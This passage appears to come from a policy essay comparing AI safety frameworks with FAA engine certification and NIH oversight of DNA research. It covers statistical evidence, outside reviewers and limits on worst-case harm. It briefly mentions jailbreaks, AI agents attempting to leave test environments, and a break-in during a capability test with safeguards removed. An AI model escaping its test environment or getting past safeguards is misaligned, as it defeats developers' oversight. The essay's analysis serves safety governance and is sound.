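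Developers could respond by making each approval narrower. The FAA approved a particular combination of aircraft and engine, and a developer could likewise assess a particular model together with its tools, safeguards and users. Evidence about one combination would justify loosening only for that combination. The FAA also had a method, introduced with the Boeing 777, for new planes without a service record. The manufacturer had to show that it had removed the design flaws of earlier planes, pass demanding tests on the ground and in flight, and report and correct problems after the plane entered service. A developer could use the same approach for a new model, but engineers understand why engines fail much better than anyone understands why a model misbehaves.

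Repeated trials like those of aircraft engines are easier to get for some AI risks than for others. An engine type with 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would have about five in 250,000 hours. If its true rate were 0.05, it would have only about a 1.5% chance of five or fewer. The FAA could therefore distinguish a good engine from a mediocre one, and pilots usually landed safely after a single shutdown, so few people died while it gathered the evidence. Similarly, successful jailbreaks and attempts by AI agents to leave a test environment can be serious, but they happen often enough for their rates to be measured and usually fall well short of a catastrophe. A developer could loosen some safeguards if these rates were low enough, and restore them if the rates rose.

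Catastrophes are too rare for a developer to establish their risk by observation alone. To be 95% confident that a kind of model causes a catastrophe less than once in 1,000 years of use, a developer would need to observe about 3,000 years of use without one, counted across all the models in service. It would also have to assume that the risk stayed the same throughout, and by then newer models would have replaced the ones it had studied.

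An outside decision-maker is easier to provide. The FAA could refuse an airline's request and withdraw an approval the day it learned of a problem, whereas outside reviewers of AI companies can usually only publish an opinion. A developer could let a reviewer block any loosening of its framework but remain free to tighten it immediately. The DNA case suggests that a reviewer can be useful without being fully independent. NIH had a stake in the research, but it published its proposals, heard objections in public, and brought in people from outside the field.

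The hardest feature to copy is a limit on how bad a failure can be. Losing both engines over an ocean could kill several hundred people, and the FAA could then ground similar planes. A released pathogen or a stolen model might do far more harm before anyone could stop it. The scientists at Asilomar feared harm of that kind too. NIH could not test the danger by waiting to see whether an epidemic occurred, so its researchers made the bacteria they were worried about and tried to infect mice with them inside a sealed laboratory. AI developers can run comparable experiments by removing a model's safeguards and testing whether it can carry out the steps of an attack. They have to secure the test environment first, because the break-in at Hugging Face began during a test of this sort.
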